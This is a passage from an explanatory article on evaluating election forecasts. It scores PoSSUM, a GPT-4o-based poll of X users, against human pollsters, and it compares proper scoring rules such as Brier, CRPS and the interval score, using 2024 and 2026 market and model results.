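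Like OVL, a single Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether two distributions differ in centre or in spread. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) therefore also report the differences in mean and standard deviation in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They compared two ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to predict how 20 demographic groups would answer 84 policy questions. The model either answered each question 20 times as a member of the group or directly estimated the percentage of the group giving each answer. The direct method had the smaller Wasserstein distance in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons.

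Measuring the averages and the spread separately showed why. The direct method's averages were usually closer to the real ones, and its answers were only slightly too spread out. The simulated individuals' answers varied far too little, and in many cases all 20 gave the same answer. Anyone comparing two election forecasts can similarly publish the gap between their medians and the ratio of their interval widths alongside the OVL.

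## How did an AI-run poll score against human pollsters in 2024?

Cerina applied all five scores to PoSSUM (Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs), a poll in which a large language model (LLM) read people's posts on X, formerly Twitter, and filled in a survey form for each person. Multimodal LLMs can read images as well as text.

Cerina ran five of these polls between August and October 2024 and published them during the campaign. The main scores come from the last poll, which ran from 17 to 26 October, covered about 1,050 users and gave Trump a 65% chance of winning.

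### From posts to state estimates

Cerina used two kinds of search to find users and gave them equal weight. One search collected recent tweets that mentioned any of the candidates, which mostly finds people who follow politics closely. The other searches used trending topics to bring in people who rarely post about politics.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then screened the accounts, removing organisations, bots and people outside the United States, and estimated each remaining user's sex, age, ethnicity, income and 2020 vote. Cerina kept a user only if the quota for that combination of traits still had room. The quotas matched the make-up of a random sample of adults, but those for the youngest and oldest people were hard to fill.

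For each user who passed, the model read the latest 20 tweets, or 40 if the user came from a trending topic. For each question, it had to write its reasons before choosing the most likely answer from a fixed list. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers, so Cerina asked about the vote with four kinds of prompt and took the majority answer.

MRP turned these answers into estimates for the 54 electoral college districts. The population figures came from the 2021 American Community Survey, a large government survey. Cerina added estimates of 2020 votes from a separate survey of 60,000 people and adjusted them to match each state's actual result.

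GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have included the 2024 result. In studies of the 2020 election, language models may have reproduced the result from their training data.

The model also rated, from 0 to 100, how much it was speculating about each answer. Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 had a speculation rating above 80 on at least one answer that the MRP model needed. Removing such users left 377 in the final poll and made the state estimates much worse. Cerina concludes that the speculative answers contained useful information, because removing pure noise should have improved the estimates. But losing almost two-thirds of a sample strengthens partial pooling and so increases attenuation, whatever the quality of the lost answers. Removing the same number of users at random would show how much of the loss in accuracy came from the smaller sample alone.

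### High and low scores for the same estimates

The table gives the final poll's scores on the margin. The last column follows from the other two.

| | All 54 districts | Seven swing states | Other 47 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct winners | 53 | 6 | 47 |
| Bias | -2.6 | -1.2 | -2.8 |
| RMSE | 7.3 | about 3 | about 7.7 |
| 90% coverage | 61% | 6 of 7 | 57% |
| Rank correlation | 0.97 | negative | |

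The poll predicted the right winner in 98% of districts but typically missed the margin by 7 points. Both results are possible because attenuation causes the largest errors in safe states, where they rarely change the predicted winner. Attenuation also explains why interval coverage was much better in the swing states.

The smaller bias in the swing states has a different cause. These states moved towards Trump by an average of 3.5 points between 2020 and 2024, while the country moved by 5.9. The poll found a national movement of only 2.5 points, so it underestimated the movement less in the swing states than elsewhere.

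Nevada was the only district where the poll had the wrong winner. It had Harris ahead, but its 90% interval included Trump's 3.1-point win, so the error lowers the count of correct winners but not the interval coverage. Arizona was the only swing state whose result fell outside the 90% interval. The poll correctly had Trump ahead there but underestimated his margin, so that error lowers only the coverage.

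The same two states, Arizona and Nevada, could account for the negative rank correlation. Arizona was the most Republican of the seven states and Nevada the third most. A forecast that ranked Nevada as the most Democratic and Arizona as the second most, with the other five in the correct order, would have a ρ of -0.04. Cerina attributes the errors in both states to the poll's failure to detect a shift towards Trump among Hispanic voters.

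Scores on the margin also don't show errors in smaller candidates' shares. Cerina found that state estimates from all five polls combined were, on average, 3.6 points too high for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points too high for Cornel West, a left-wing independent. Cerina argues that West's extra votes came from Harris's share. If so, they offset part of the poll's bias against Trump and made the margin look more accurate than the vote shares behind it.

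Cerina suggests several reasons for the overestimates. The searches included the minor candidates' names, which may have brought in too many of their supporters. GPT-4o's training data on the race also came from a time when Kennedy was polling well, and the model was given no information about his later endorsement of Trump.

### How much did the tweets contribute?

A much simpler forecast takes only the national movement of 2.5 points from PoSSUM and adds it to every district's 2020 margin. It would also have called 53 of 54 winners correctly, missing Michigan instead of Nevada. In the swing states, its point estimates score at least as well as the poll's on every measure.

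| Seven swing states | PoSSUM | 2020 margins plus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winners | 6 | 6 |
| Bias | -1.2 | -1.0 |
| RMSE | about 3 | 1.9 |
| Rank correlation | negative | 0.5 |

The simple forecast's RMSE over all districts would have been roughly 4 points, compared with PoSSUM's 7.3. This estimate assumes that the average district swung as much as the country and that individual swings varied around that average by about 2 points, as the high correlation between the 2020 and 2024 results implies.

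PoSSUM's estimate of the national swing was therefore useful, though too small. Its state estimates were less accurate than each state's 2020 result shifted by that estimated swing. This comparison is somewhat harsh because state swings in 2024 were unusually uniform. In an election where the parties' coalitions changed more, adding a constant to old results would work less well, and a model of individual voters would have a better chance of beating it.

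Cerina also raises the possibility that a language model given only a list of demographic characteristics, without any tweets, could have done as well. Running the same MRP model on labels produced with and without the tweets could test this, but repeating the exercise for 2024 would no longer be a fair test. OpenAI has changed GPT-4o since the election, and newer models may have been trained on the result.

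### Turning other polls into distributions

To compare PoSSUM with human pollsters, Cerina took each pollster's latest poll of Trump against Harris in each state from FiveThirtyEight's database. This gave 464 polls by 137 pollsters, covering 48 districts.

Cerina then generated as many draws for each poll as PoSSUM had, from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the numbers of respondents who supported each candidate:

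(Trump share, Harris share, other share) ~ Dirichlet(N₁, N₂, N₃)

If a poll has 400 Trump supporters, 390 Harris supporters and 10 supporters of other candidates, Trump leads by 1.25 points in the average draw. The standard deviation of the margin is about 3.5 points, so the 90% interval runs from -4.5 to +7.0. The calculation excludes respondents who named no candidate.

The draws make it possible to calculate coverage and overlap for pollsters who never published an interval. But Cerina constructed these intervals, and their width depends almost entirely on the number of respondents. In a close race between two candidates, the interval extends 8.2 points either side for a poll of 400 people and 3.3 points for a poll of 2,500. So if two pollsters make identical errors, the one who interviewed fewer people will usually have better coverage.

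### The results against named pollsters

Cerina scored PoSSUM and each pollster on the districts they had in common. The table gives PoSSUM's RMSE on the margin minus the pollster's, so a negative number means PoSSUM was more accurate.

| Pollster | Difference in RMSE |
|---|---|
| CNN/SSRS | -3.3 |
| Washington Post/George Mason | -1.8 |
| YouGov | -1.1 |
| Marist | -0.5 |
| New York Times/Siena | -0.5 |
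| Morning Consult | +0.6 |
| Trafalgar | +0.7 |
| Emerson | +1.4 |
| Fabrizio/McLaughlin | +1.4 |
| ActiVote | +2.1 |
| AtlasIntel | +2.2 |

Overall, PoSSUM's RMSE was about the same as the average pollster's and lower than that of FiveThirtyEight's highest-rated pollsters. This is respectable for a national sample with about 20 users per state, although the MRP model also used the 2020 results.

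PoSSUM did better than the top-rated pollsters mainly because it was less biased against Trump. One election isn't enough to tell whether that came from a better method or from a pro-Republican lean that happened to help in 2024. Pasek and colleagues found that Republican-affiliated polling firms were slightly more accurate than others that year. They suspect that these firms tend to publish more Republican-friendly numbers, which helps only when the average poll is too Democratic. They found no such advantage in 2022, when the average poll wasn't too Democratic.

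Silver Bulletin also updated its pollster ratings with the 2024 results, and *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports big changes, including at the top of the list. A poll that beat the highest-rated pollsters of October 2024 therefore may not have beaten those that turned out to be the best.

### Was the comparison fair?

Both forecasts in each pair covered the same districts, which is the right way to compare them. Cerina thinks this favoured the human pollsters, who could choose states they knew well or that attracted wide interest. But pollsters mostly chose swing states, where PoSSUM also did best. Its RMSE rose from about 3 points in the swing states to 7.7 elsewhere. The average absolute error of human polls also rose outside the swing states, but less steeply, from 2.3 to 4.3 points. PoSSUM would probably have done worse against the human pollsters if the comparison had covered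 every state.

Readers also can't use the differences to rank the pollsters against each other, since each difference comes from its own set of districts. In the invented election, the attenuated Forecast B would beat Forecast A by 2.5 points of RMSE if A's pollster had worked only in the two close states, but would lose by 1.1 points if that pollster had worked in all six. AtlasIntel's advantage over PoSSUM was 3.3 points larger than YouGov's, but AtlasIntel wasn't necessarily 3.3 points more accurate than YouGov in the same states.

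A cleaner ranking would include only pollsters that covered all seven swing states and score them only on those states, but this would leave out most of the 137. Alternatively, an analyst could fit a single model to all the errors to estimate both how hard each state was to poll and how accurate each pollster was.

Many of the comparisons rest on very few districts. Cerina leaves pollsters with only one district out of the charts of individual pollsters. The charts of rank correlation and correct winners also leave out those with two or three, but pollsters with two districts are still scored on RMSE. If two equally good forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, their RMSEs will differ by at least 2 points about 30% of the time over two districts, and about 7% of the time over seven. With so many pollsters, some will seem much better or worse than PoSSUM by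 chance.

The polls also differed in age. Cerina accepted any poll taken since 25 July, so a pollster's August poll of a state could be compared with a PoSSUM estimate from late October. Other pollsters were still interviewing in November, after PoSSUM had finished. Pasek and colleagues' figures suggest that a few days made little difference near the end. State presidential polls from the last two weeks missed the margin by 3.0 points on average, and those from the last three days by 2.7. Those figures don't measure how much less accurate an August poll would be, so a fairer test would limit both sides to the same dates.

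When comparing coverage, Cerina does not penalise intervals that cover more than 90% of results. A pollster with small samples could therefore cover every result and rank above one whose coverage was exactly 90%. Ranking pollsters by how far their coverage is from 90% would fix this in principle, but a pollster with two districts can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, it would score 100% about four times in five, assuming independent errors.

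### What does overlap with the polls add?

Cerina also calculated the overlap coefficient, the area shared by two densities, between PoSSUM and each pollster. Anyone could have computed it in October, before the result was known. It can also be calculated for groups such as voters under 25, and it accounts for uncertainty as well as point estimates.

But overlap between an AI poll and the human polls can't show whether either is right. State polls in 2024 were on average 2.6 points too Democratic. We can illustrate this with a state that Trump won by 2.6 points, where the human polls showed a tie, and three possible AI polls. The human and AI polls all have a standard deviation of 3 points.

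| AI poll's estimate | Error | Overlap with the human polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2.6 | 1.00 |
| +2.6 | 0 | 0.66 |
| -2.6 | -5.2 | 0.66 |

The AI poll that copies the human polls gets a perfect score, even though it repeats their error. The AI poll that is exactly right scores no better than the one whose error is twice that of the human polls. If AI developers chose between methods by their overlap with existing polls, they would discard any method that corrected a mistake the pollsters shared.

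Close agreement between polls is not strong evidence of accuracy, even when humans run all of them. Pasek and colleagues measured how much polls of the same swing state differed from each other in the last two weeks of each campaign. The standard deviation of their margins fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 3.3 in 2020 and 2.3 in 2024, but the polls still leaned the same way.

Some observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their numbers to match those already published. Pasek and colleagues tested this by comparing each poll with two averages of other polls, one from the week before its release and one from the week after. A herding pollster's results should be closer to the earlier average, but only one firm's were significantly closer. More likely, pollsters now use similar methods, including weighting by how people voted in the previous election. When Pasek and colleagues weighted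 the raw data from several polls in the same way, the results moved closer together.

PoSSUM uses the 2020 vote in its quotas and its MRP model, so some of its agreement with human polls could come from that vote. An AI poll that used no information from the current campaign could still overlap well with human polls by starting from the last election's results.

### How poll size changes the overlap

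The Dirichlet draws are also a problem because they contain only sampling error. Assuming an AI poll's estimate for a close state has a standard deviation of 3 points, the table shows its overlap with human polls of different sizes when the estimates are identical and when they are 2 points apart.

| Respondents in human poll | 90% interval | Overlap, same estimate | Overlap, 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
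| 400 | ±8.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | ±5.2 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | ±3.3 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | ±1.6 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The AI poll overlaps most with polls of about 1,000 people, because their distributions are about as wide as the AI poll's. A poll of 10,000 whose estimate matches the AI poll's exactly gets a lower overlap than a poll of 400 whose estimate differs by 2 points. Ranking pollsters by overlap therefore partly ranks them by sample size.

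The Dirichlet widths are too narrow as forecasts of the result, but they can be too wide as estimates of how much polls vary from one sample to the next. This is because they ignore weighting by past vote, which makes polls more stable. Sampling alone should make polls of 800 people vary by about 3.5 points on the margin, yet the swing-state polls varied by 2.3. Random samples would need about 1,900 respondents each to vary that little.

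A better comparison would give every human poll a realistic total error, based on how far similar polls have missed in the past. Most of the differences due to sample size would then disappear, because sampling error is only part of that total. The lack of a true result to compare against would still be a problem.

Overlap is more useful for detecting large errors than for scoring a poll's accuracy. If an AI poll barely overlaps with a dozen human polls, someone has made a large error, and the developer should look for it before publishing. Very high overlap is much weaker evidence that the AI poll is right.

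### Groups whose votes nobody counts

For demographic groups, Cerina applied the p-value check to the change in the margin since 2020. The p-value is the share of draws at least as extreme as the observed value. The observed national change comes from the certified results, but the benchmark for groups is an average of human polls taken at the same time.

| Group | PoSSUM's change | Benchmark change | Difference | p-value |
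|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 | 5.9 | -3.3 | 0.087 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.462 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 | -17.8 | 0.004 |
| Aged 18–25 | 1.9 | 21.4 | -19.5 | 0.004 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.0 | -3.0 | 3.1 | 0.175 |
| College degree | 3.5 | 13.5 | -10.0 | 0.000 |

The group p-values therefore measure agreement with polls, just as overlap does. They are also calculated as if the polls' average were exact. Pasek and colleagues found that some surveys had Harris ahead by 25 points among Hispanic voters while others had her behind, so the average is much more uncertain than the calculation assumes, and the p-values are probably too small.

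Cerina interprets these figures as moderate support for PoSSUM. Five of the 14 p-values, including the national one, are at or below 0.1. A calibrated forecast should produce about three, because Cerina always counts draws on the side where the benchmark fell, which doubles the chance of such a value from 10% to 20%. The excess is small, but the worst misses are far too large to be explained by chance.

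PoSSUM moved in the same direction as the polls in 12 of 13 groups, but guessing "towards Trump" every time would have matched the polls just as often, because they showed every group except the over-65s moving that way. PoSSUM did better on the size of the changes. Its average difference from the benchmark was 5.1 points, compared with 6.4 from applying its national change of 2.5 points to every group.

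The p-values also exaggerate PoSSUM's advantage over YouGov. YouGov underestimated the national change by 4.0 points and PoSSUM by 3.3, but their p-values were 0.000 and 0.087, mostly because YouGov's forecast distribution was narrower. The probabilities Cerina reports for each forecast getting the direction wrong imply standard deviations of about 0.9 points for YouGov and 2.3 for PoSSUM. With PoSSUM's wider distribution, YouGov's larger error would have had a p-value of about 0.04. YouGov's distribution was narrow because Cerina combined several of its polls and counted only their sampling error.

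PoSSUM's clearest failure is its result for Hispanic voters. Pew Research Center estimated, from a survey of people who had voted, that Harris won Hispanic voters by 51% to 48%, after Biden had won them by 61% to 36%, a 22-point shift in the margin towards Trump. PoSSUM found a shift of 1 point and the polls' average found 19, so the disagreement with the polls was a valid warning in this case. The polls also seem to have slightly underestimated the shift. Pasek and colleagues likewise concluded from post-election studies that pre-election polls had overstated Hispanic support for Harris.

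Cerina's explanation is that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes. It may have labelled Hispanic Trump supporters as white because they didn't fit the stereotype of a Hispanic voter, or inferred that members of minorities do not vote Republican. Mislabelling Trump supporters as white would leave the overall vote unchanged but make the voters still labelled Hispanic look too Democratic. MRP would then carry that error into the estimates for states with many Hispanic residents, such as Arizona and Nevada.

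The miss among the youngest voters is harder to interpret because pollsters use different age groups. Cerina's benchmark for ages 18 to 25 included polls whose youngest group also contained people in their late twenties or older. Excluding those polls brought the average much closer to PoSSUM's figure, so some of the 19.5-point difference came from comparing different age ranges.

An estimate can also agree with the polls and still be wrong. For Black voters, PoSSUM matched the polling benchmark almost exactly, showing the margin changing by about 8 points. Pew estimated that Trump's share of the Black vote rose from 8% to 15%. If the Democratic share fell by about as much, the margin moved by some 14 points, and both PoSSUM and the polls understated the change.

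Cerina proposes a test that would reduce the dependence on other polls. Researchers could survey people who agree to share their social-media accounts, have the model answer the same questionnaire from their posts, and compare the two sets of answers. This would measure how often the model misclassifies a Hispanic Trump voter as white, which can't be determined from state results or overlap with other polls.

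## Would a single proper scoring rule do better?

PoSSUM called 53 of 54 winners and put the districts in nearly the right order, but its intervals covered only 61% of the results. The five scores include no rule for weighing these findings against each other. Statisticians often avoid the problem by grading the whole predictive distribution with a proper scoring rule, which gives a single score that forecasters can't expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs.

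### What propriety requires

Let S(P, y) be the penalty for a forecast P when the result is y, so lower is better. If a forecaster's real belief is the distribution Q, the score is proper when, for every Q and P:

Expected S(Q, y) ≤ expected S(P, y), with y following Q

The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Strictness matters because a rule that gave every forecast a penalty of 7 would be proper but useless.

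None of the five scores is strictly proper for a full predictive distribution. Squared error comes closest, because its expected value is lowest when forecasters report the mean of their belief, but they can attach any spread to that mean without changing the score. Bias and rank correlation also ignore the spread, and forecasters can maximize the overlap coefficient by copying the comparison forecast, whatever they believe.

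Scoring forecasts by coverage can reward dishonesty. Suppose a grader ranks forecasters by how close their coverage is to 90% over 54 districts. An honest, calibrated forecaster with independent errors will miss the target by about 3 percentage points on average. A forecaster who submits 49 intervals that include every possible result and five that include none will always miss it by 0.7 points.

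### The Brier score

For a forecast of who wins, the usual proper rule is the Brier score:

Brier = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of a win, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without the squaring, the rule would be improper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

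The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster, unless the outcome is certain. For example, a calibrated forecaster of events with a 66% chance should expect a Brier score of about 0.22. Morris writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, but that would also require certainty.

Proper scoring rules also do little to discourage small distortions. Gelman and colleagues note that events FiveThirtyEight had given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time, although they caution that this record covers few elections. Understating a probability by 8 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0064. Gelman and colleagues suggest that forecasters gain more from caution, because a confident forecast that fails hurts their reputation more than a successful one helps it.

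### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a margin, it uses the height of the predictive density at the result:

Log score = −ln p(y)

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes:

Log score = ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term rises as the forecast gets vaguer, and the last rises as the error grows relative to the stated uncertainty. A forecaster who misreports worsens their expected score by the KL divergence between what they believe and what they state.

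The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. After Trump won in 2016, a model that had given him a 1% chance received a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. If it had given him 0.01%, its Brier penalty would have been almost the same, but its logarithmic penalty would have doubled to 9.2. The logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event happens after a model gave it zero probability, so one such mistake outweighs any number of good forecasts, and whether it should is a matter of taste.

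Computing the score from draws requires the same density estimates as the overlap coefficient, and the bandwidth matters most when the result lies beyond nearly all the draws.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids density estimation by using the cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − [y ≤ x])² dx

The bracket is 1 if the actual margin is at most x and 0 otherwise, so the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "the margin is at most x". The CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold x, not just the margin of zero that separates a win from a loss.

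It is easy to compute from draws:

CRPS = (average distance from a draw to the result) − ½ (average distance between two draws)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in percentage points. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error, so a grader can put forecasters who publish only point estimates in the same table as those who publish full distributions.

For a normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ and φ as the height of the standard bell curve:

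CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

If a forecast misses by 3 points and its stated standard deviation is 3, then z is 1 and the score is 3 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 1.81. The same miss would score 2.44 with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.99 with a standard deviation of 6. Lower scores are better, so the rule penalizes both overconfidence and vagueness.

That comparison uses only one result. If the forecast had hit the result exactly, the CRPS would be 0.23, 0.70 and 1.40 for standard deviations of 1, 3 and 6, so the most confident forecaster would win. Propriety concerns the average score over many results. If the errors really have a standard deviation of 3, the three forecasters will average 1.96, 1.69 and 1.97, so the one who used 3 will do best.

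### The interval score

Many forecasters publish only an interval. For a 90% interval from L to U, the interval score is:

Interval score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance from the result to the nearest end, if the result is outside)

The multiplier is 20 because 5% of the probability, or 1 in 20, should lie beyond each end of the interval. Raising the upper end by 1 point always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by up to 20 when the result lies above that end. These effects balance on average when the chance of a result above the upper end is 1 in 20, so that end should be at the 95th percentile. By the same argument, the lower end should be at the 5th. For a central interval at another level, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside, which gives 4 for a 50% interval.

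The table compares the three rules for normal forecasts that each miss by 3 points.

| Stated standard deviation | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 5.42 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.52 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 2.84 | 19.7 |

All three scores rank the forecasts in the same order, but the interval score penalizes a wrong width far more heavily. The CRPS penalizes it less, so it can take many results to show that a forecaster's intervals are too wide or too narrow.

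### Scoring the six states

In the invented election, every 90% interval is 10 points wide. Forecasts A and C have intervals that contain the result in every state, so their interval score is always 10. Forecast B's interval misses the result by 1 point in state 1 and by 2.2 points in state 6, which raises its scores there to 30 and 54 and its average to 20.7. The table also shows scores under the other rules, using the same bell curves.

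| Forecast | Brier | Log score on the margin | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.067 | 2.52 | 1.80 | 10.0 |
| B | 0.045 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 20.7 |
| C | 0.210 | 2.36 | 1.41 | 10.0 |

Every rule in the table is proper, yet the best forecast depends on which rule is used. Forecast C has the best CRPS and logarithmic score but by far the worst Brier score, because it favoured the wrong candidate in both close states. Forecast B has the best Brier score and is worst on every other rule. Propriety guarantees only that each forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what they believe, so different proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasters in different orders.

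Averaging over states also causes the same problem for CRPS as for RMSE. States 1 and 6, where nobody doubted the winner, account for two-thirds of B's total CRPS. In the two close states alone, B's average CRPS is 0.74, compared with 1.80 for A and 2.55 for C. The evaluator still has to decide whether to score margins or winners, and which states to include.

### Right about each state, wrong about the Electoral College

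All of these rules score one state at a time, so they ignore how the forecast links the states. Suppose seven equally weighted states will decide an election, and a candidate who leads by 2 points in each needs to win at least four. If the national and local errors used earlier have standard deviations of 3 and 2 points, the candidate has a 71% chance of winning each state.

Two forecasters can give the same distribution for each of seven states and still disagree about the candidate's chance of winning at least four. One who models the correlation between states correctly gives 74%, while one who treats the states as independent gives 89%. Both get the same Brier, logarithmic, CRPS and interval scores in every state, whatever the results.

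The energy score extends the CRPS to all the states at once. It treats each draw as a list of margins, one per state, and measures the straight-line distance between lists:

Energy score = (average distance from a draw to the result) − ½ (average distance between two draws)

The energy score is proper for the joint forecast but not very sensitive to the links between states. In the seven-state example, its expected value is about 6.1 for the correct forecast and 6.3 for the one that treats the states as independent. A difference of 3 or 4% would be hard to detect in real elections, even though assuming independence changes the candidate's chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

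The variogram score looks directly at the gaps between pairs of states:

Variogram score = Σ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ )²

The sum runs over pairs of states, the y's are the results, and the average is over the draws x. Analysts often set the power p to 0.5, but with p = 1 the rule compares gaps in points. In the example, two states typically finish 2.3 points apart, while the independent forecast implies a gap of 4.1. The independent forecast's expected score is therefore more than twice that of the correct forecast.

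The variogram score can't detect a shift shared by every state, because such a shift leaves the gaps between states unchanged. It therefore misses Forecast A's uniform bias, as well as the mistake of a forecaster who states the local error correctly but makes the national error half as large as it should be. A grader can add the CRPS of the electoral-vote total to cover this, but each election has only one such total.

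Before the 2020 vote, an early version of The Economist's forecast gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and colleagues thought their model's figure was too high, so they looked for the cause, found some bugs, and increased the correlations between states. The revised figure was only slightly lower, at 98%. They also point out that a modeller can accidentally weaken the correlations by adding independent state errors with long tails to a model whose states were properly correlated.

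### Markets and models in 2024

The Brier score is the most common proper rule in published comparisons of election forecasts, partly because it works for anything that gives a probability. That includes prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins. Observers usually read a price of 58 cents as a 58% chance that the candidate wins.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared markets with poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 campaign by averaging their daily Brier scores from 7 October to 5 November. Kalshi, one of the markets, supplied the trading data. The first column below gives the averages for the seven battleground states. The other two columns are approximations derived from the paper's scores for each state.

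| Forecaster | Brier score | Average chance given to Trump | Score if Harris had won all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.167 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 0.182 | 58% | 0.34 |
| The Economist | 0.213 | 55% | 0.30 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.230 | 53% | 0.28 |

Trump won all seven states, so forecasters ranked higher the more likely they thought he was to win them. A Harris sweep would have reversed the ranking. Kalshi also scored better than both models in every state, but this adds little information because its prices were more favourable to Trump.

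The comparison contains 210 daily scores for each forecaster but only seven outcomes, and those outcomes were closely linked. If the states had been independent, a Trump sweep would have been about 2.5 times as likely under Polymarket's probabilities as under FiveThirtyEight's. If they had behaved like a single contest, the ratio would have been 1.1. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, and even 2.5 is weak evidence that one forecaster is better than another.

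Daily averages can also reward a model whose forecast drifts predictably towards the eventual outcome, an argument Crane and Strumpf cite from Sethi and colleagues. As an alternative test, they calculated the returns of a hypothetical trader who believed each model and bought one contract a day at Kalshi's prices. In the battleground states, a trader who followed The Economist would have lost 50 cents per dollar, and one who followed FiveThirtyEight would have lost 83 cents. This test deals with the drift, but it depends on the same seven results.

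In the 24 House districts that Kalshi listed, the ranking reversed. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 and did better in 20 of them. Crane and Strumpf suspect that too little money was at stake to attract serious traders, since these contracts drew only $236,000 in six days. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week for Kalshi.

### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and forecasters began publishing Brier scores within days. Morris, whose own model was among those compared, scored the final forecasts of who would control each chamber.

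| Forecaster | House: chance given to Democrats | House: Brier | Senate: chance given to Democrats | Senate: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Control of each chamber is a single event, so the Brier score only ranks forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from the start of August, but those days are all scored against the same two outcomes.

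Rankings like this also undo the incentive to report honest probabilities, which a proper score is supposed to create. Suppose a forecaster believes the Democrats have a 92% chance of winning and the most confident rival says 96%. Stating 99% would worsen the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.005, but it would give them a 92% chance of coming first. Gelman and colleagues describe the same effect in economic studies of forecasting contests, where large rewards for the winner lead people to exaggerate how their forecasts differ from others.

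Individual races provide more outcomes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's own panel of forecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, using probabilities from the day before the vote. Assuming the Democrat would win Alaska, where counting was unfinished, the panel scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. A Republican win there would raise the scores to 0.108 and 0.130, so this one race could change either score by more than the difference between them.

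South Carolina had even more influence, accounting for more than a third of the panel's total penalty. The Democrat won after the panel had given her a 30% chance and Polymarket 26%. The panel was also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Much of the panel's advantage came from expecting Democrats to do well in a year when they did.

The New York Times analysed individual races over the whole campaign and found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of it, but pulled ahead as election day approached (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that FiftyPlusOne led over the full period and that markets were ahead on individual races in the final days. Markets may have gained at the end because traders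 can react to news after the last polls.

In 2024 the markets favoured the Republican more than the models did, and scored better. In 2026 FiftyPlusOne favoured the Democrats more than the markets did, and scored better on control of Congress. A forecaster with a fixed partisan lean would have scored well in one of those years and badly in the other, so neither comparison settles whether markets or models are better.

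Other published results use cruder measures. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) says Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that the market favourite won in 98% of races. That measure treats a favourite at 51% the same as one at 99%, and most American races have an obvious favourite. Call the Map's *Prediction game results*, which is unusual in including governors, reports that the site's own forecast picked the winner in 442 of 473 settled Senate, House and governor races. It missed the margin by an average of 6.2 points in close races, but neither figure measures how good the forecast's probabilities were.

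Call the Map's *Every forecast, side by side* (2026) makes a fuller comparison possible. It collected predictions from eight models and two markets on the morning of the election, with margins and probabilities for every Senate and governor race and the 75 closest House races. The probabilities are enough to calculate a Brier score. For the models, a grader who assumes normal distributions could also work out the standard deviation from the margin and the probability. For example, a 4-point lead with an 80% chance of winning implies a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, which is enough to calculate the CRPS. This fails when a race is forecast as a tie, because every standard deviation then gives a 50% chance.

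### What a single number leaves out

A proper score is useful when the separate scores conflict. In Cerina and Duch's study of the 2020 election, the Mechanical Turk survey and the 5-tweet sample had similar RMSEs but very different coverage. If we assume bell-shaped errors and equally wide intervals in every state, the CRPS would be about 5 points for the survey and 8 for the tweet sample. The survey was clearly the better forecast, but the RMSE alone hardly shows this.

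But Cerina and Duch couldn't learn from the CRPS how to improve the worse forecast. The next table starts with a sound forecast whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, then adds one fault at a time. The values are the averages a forecaster should expect.

| Forecast | CRPS | Bias | RMSE | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.69 | 0 | 3.0 | 90% |
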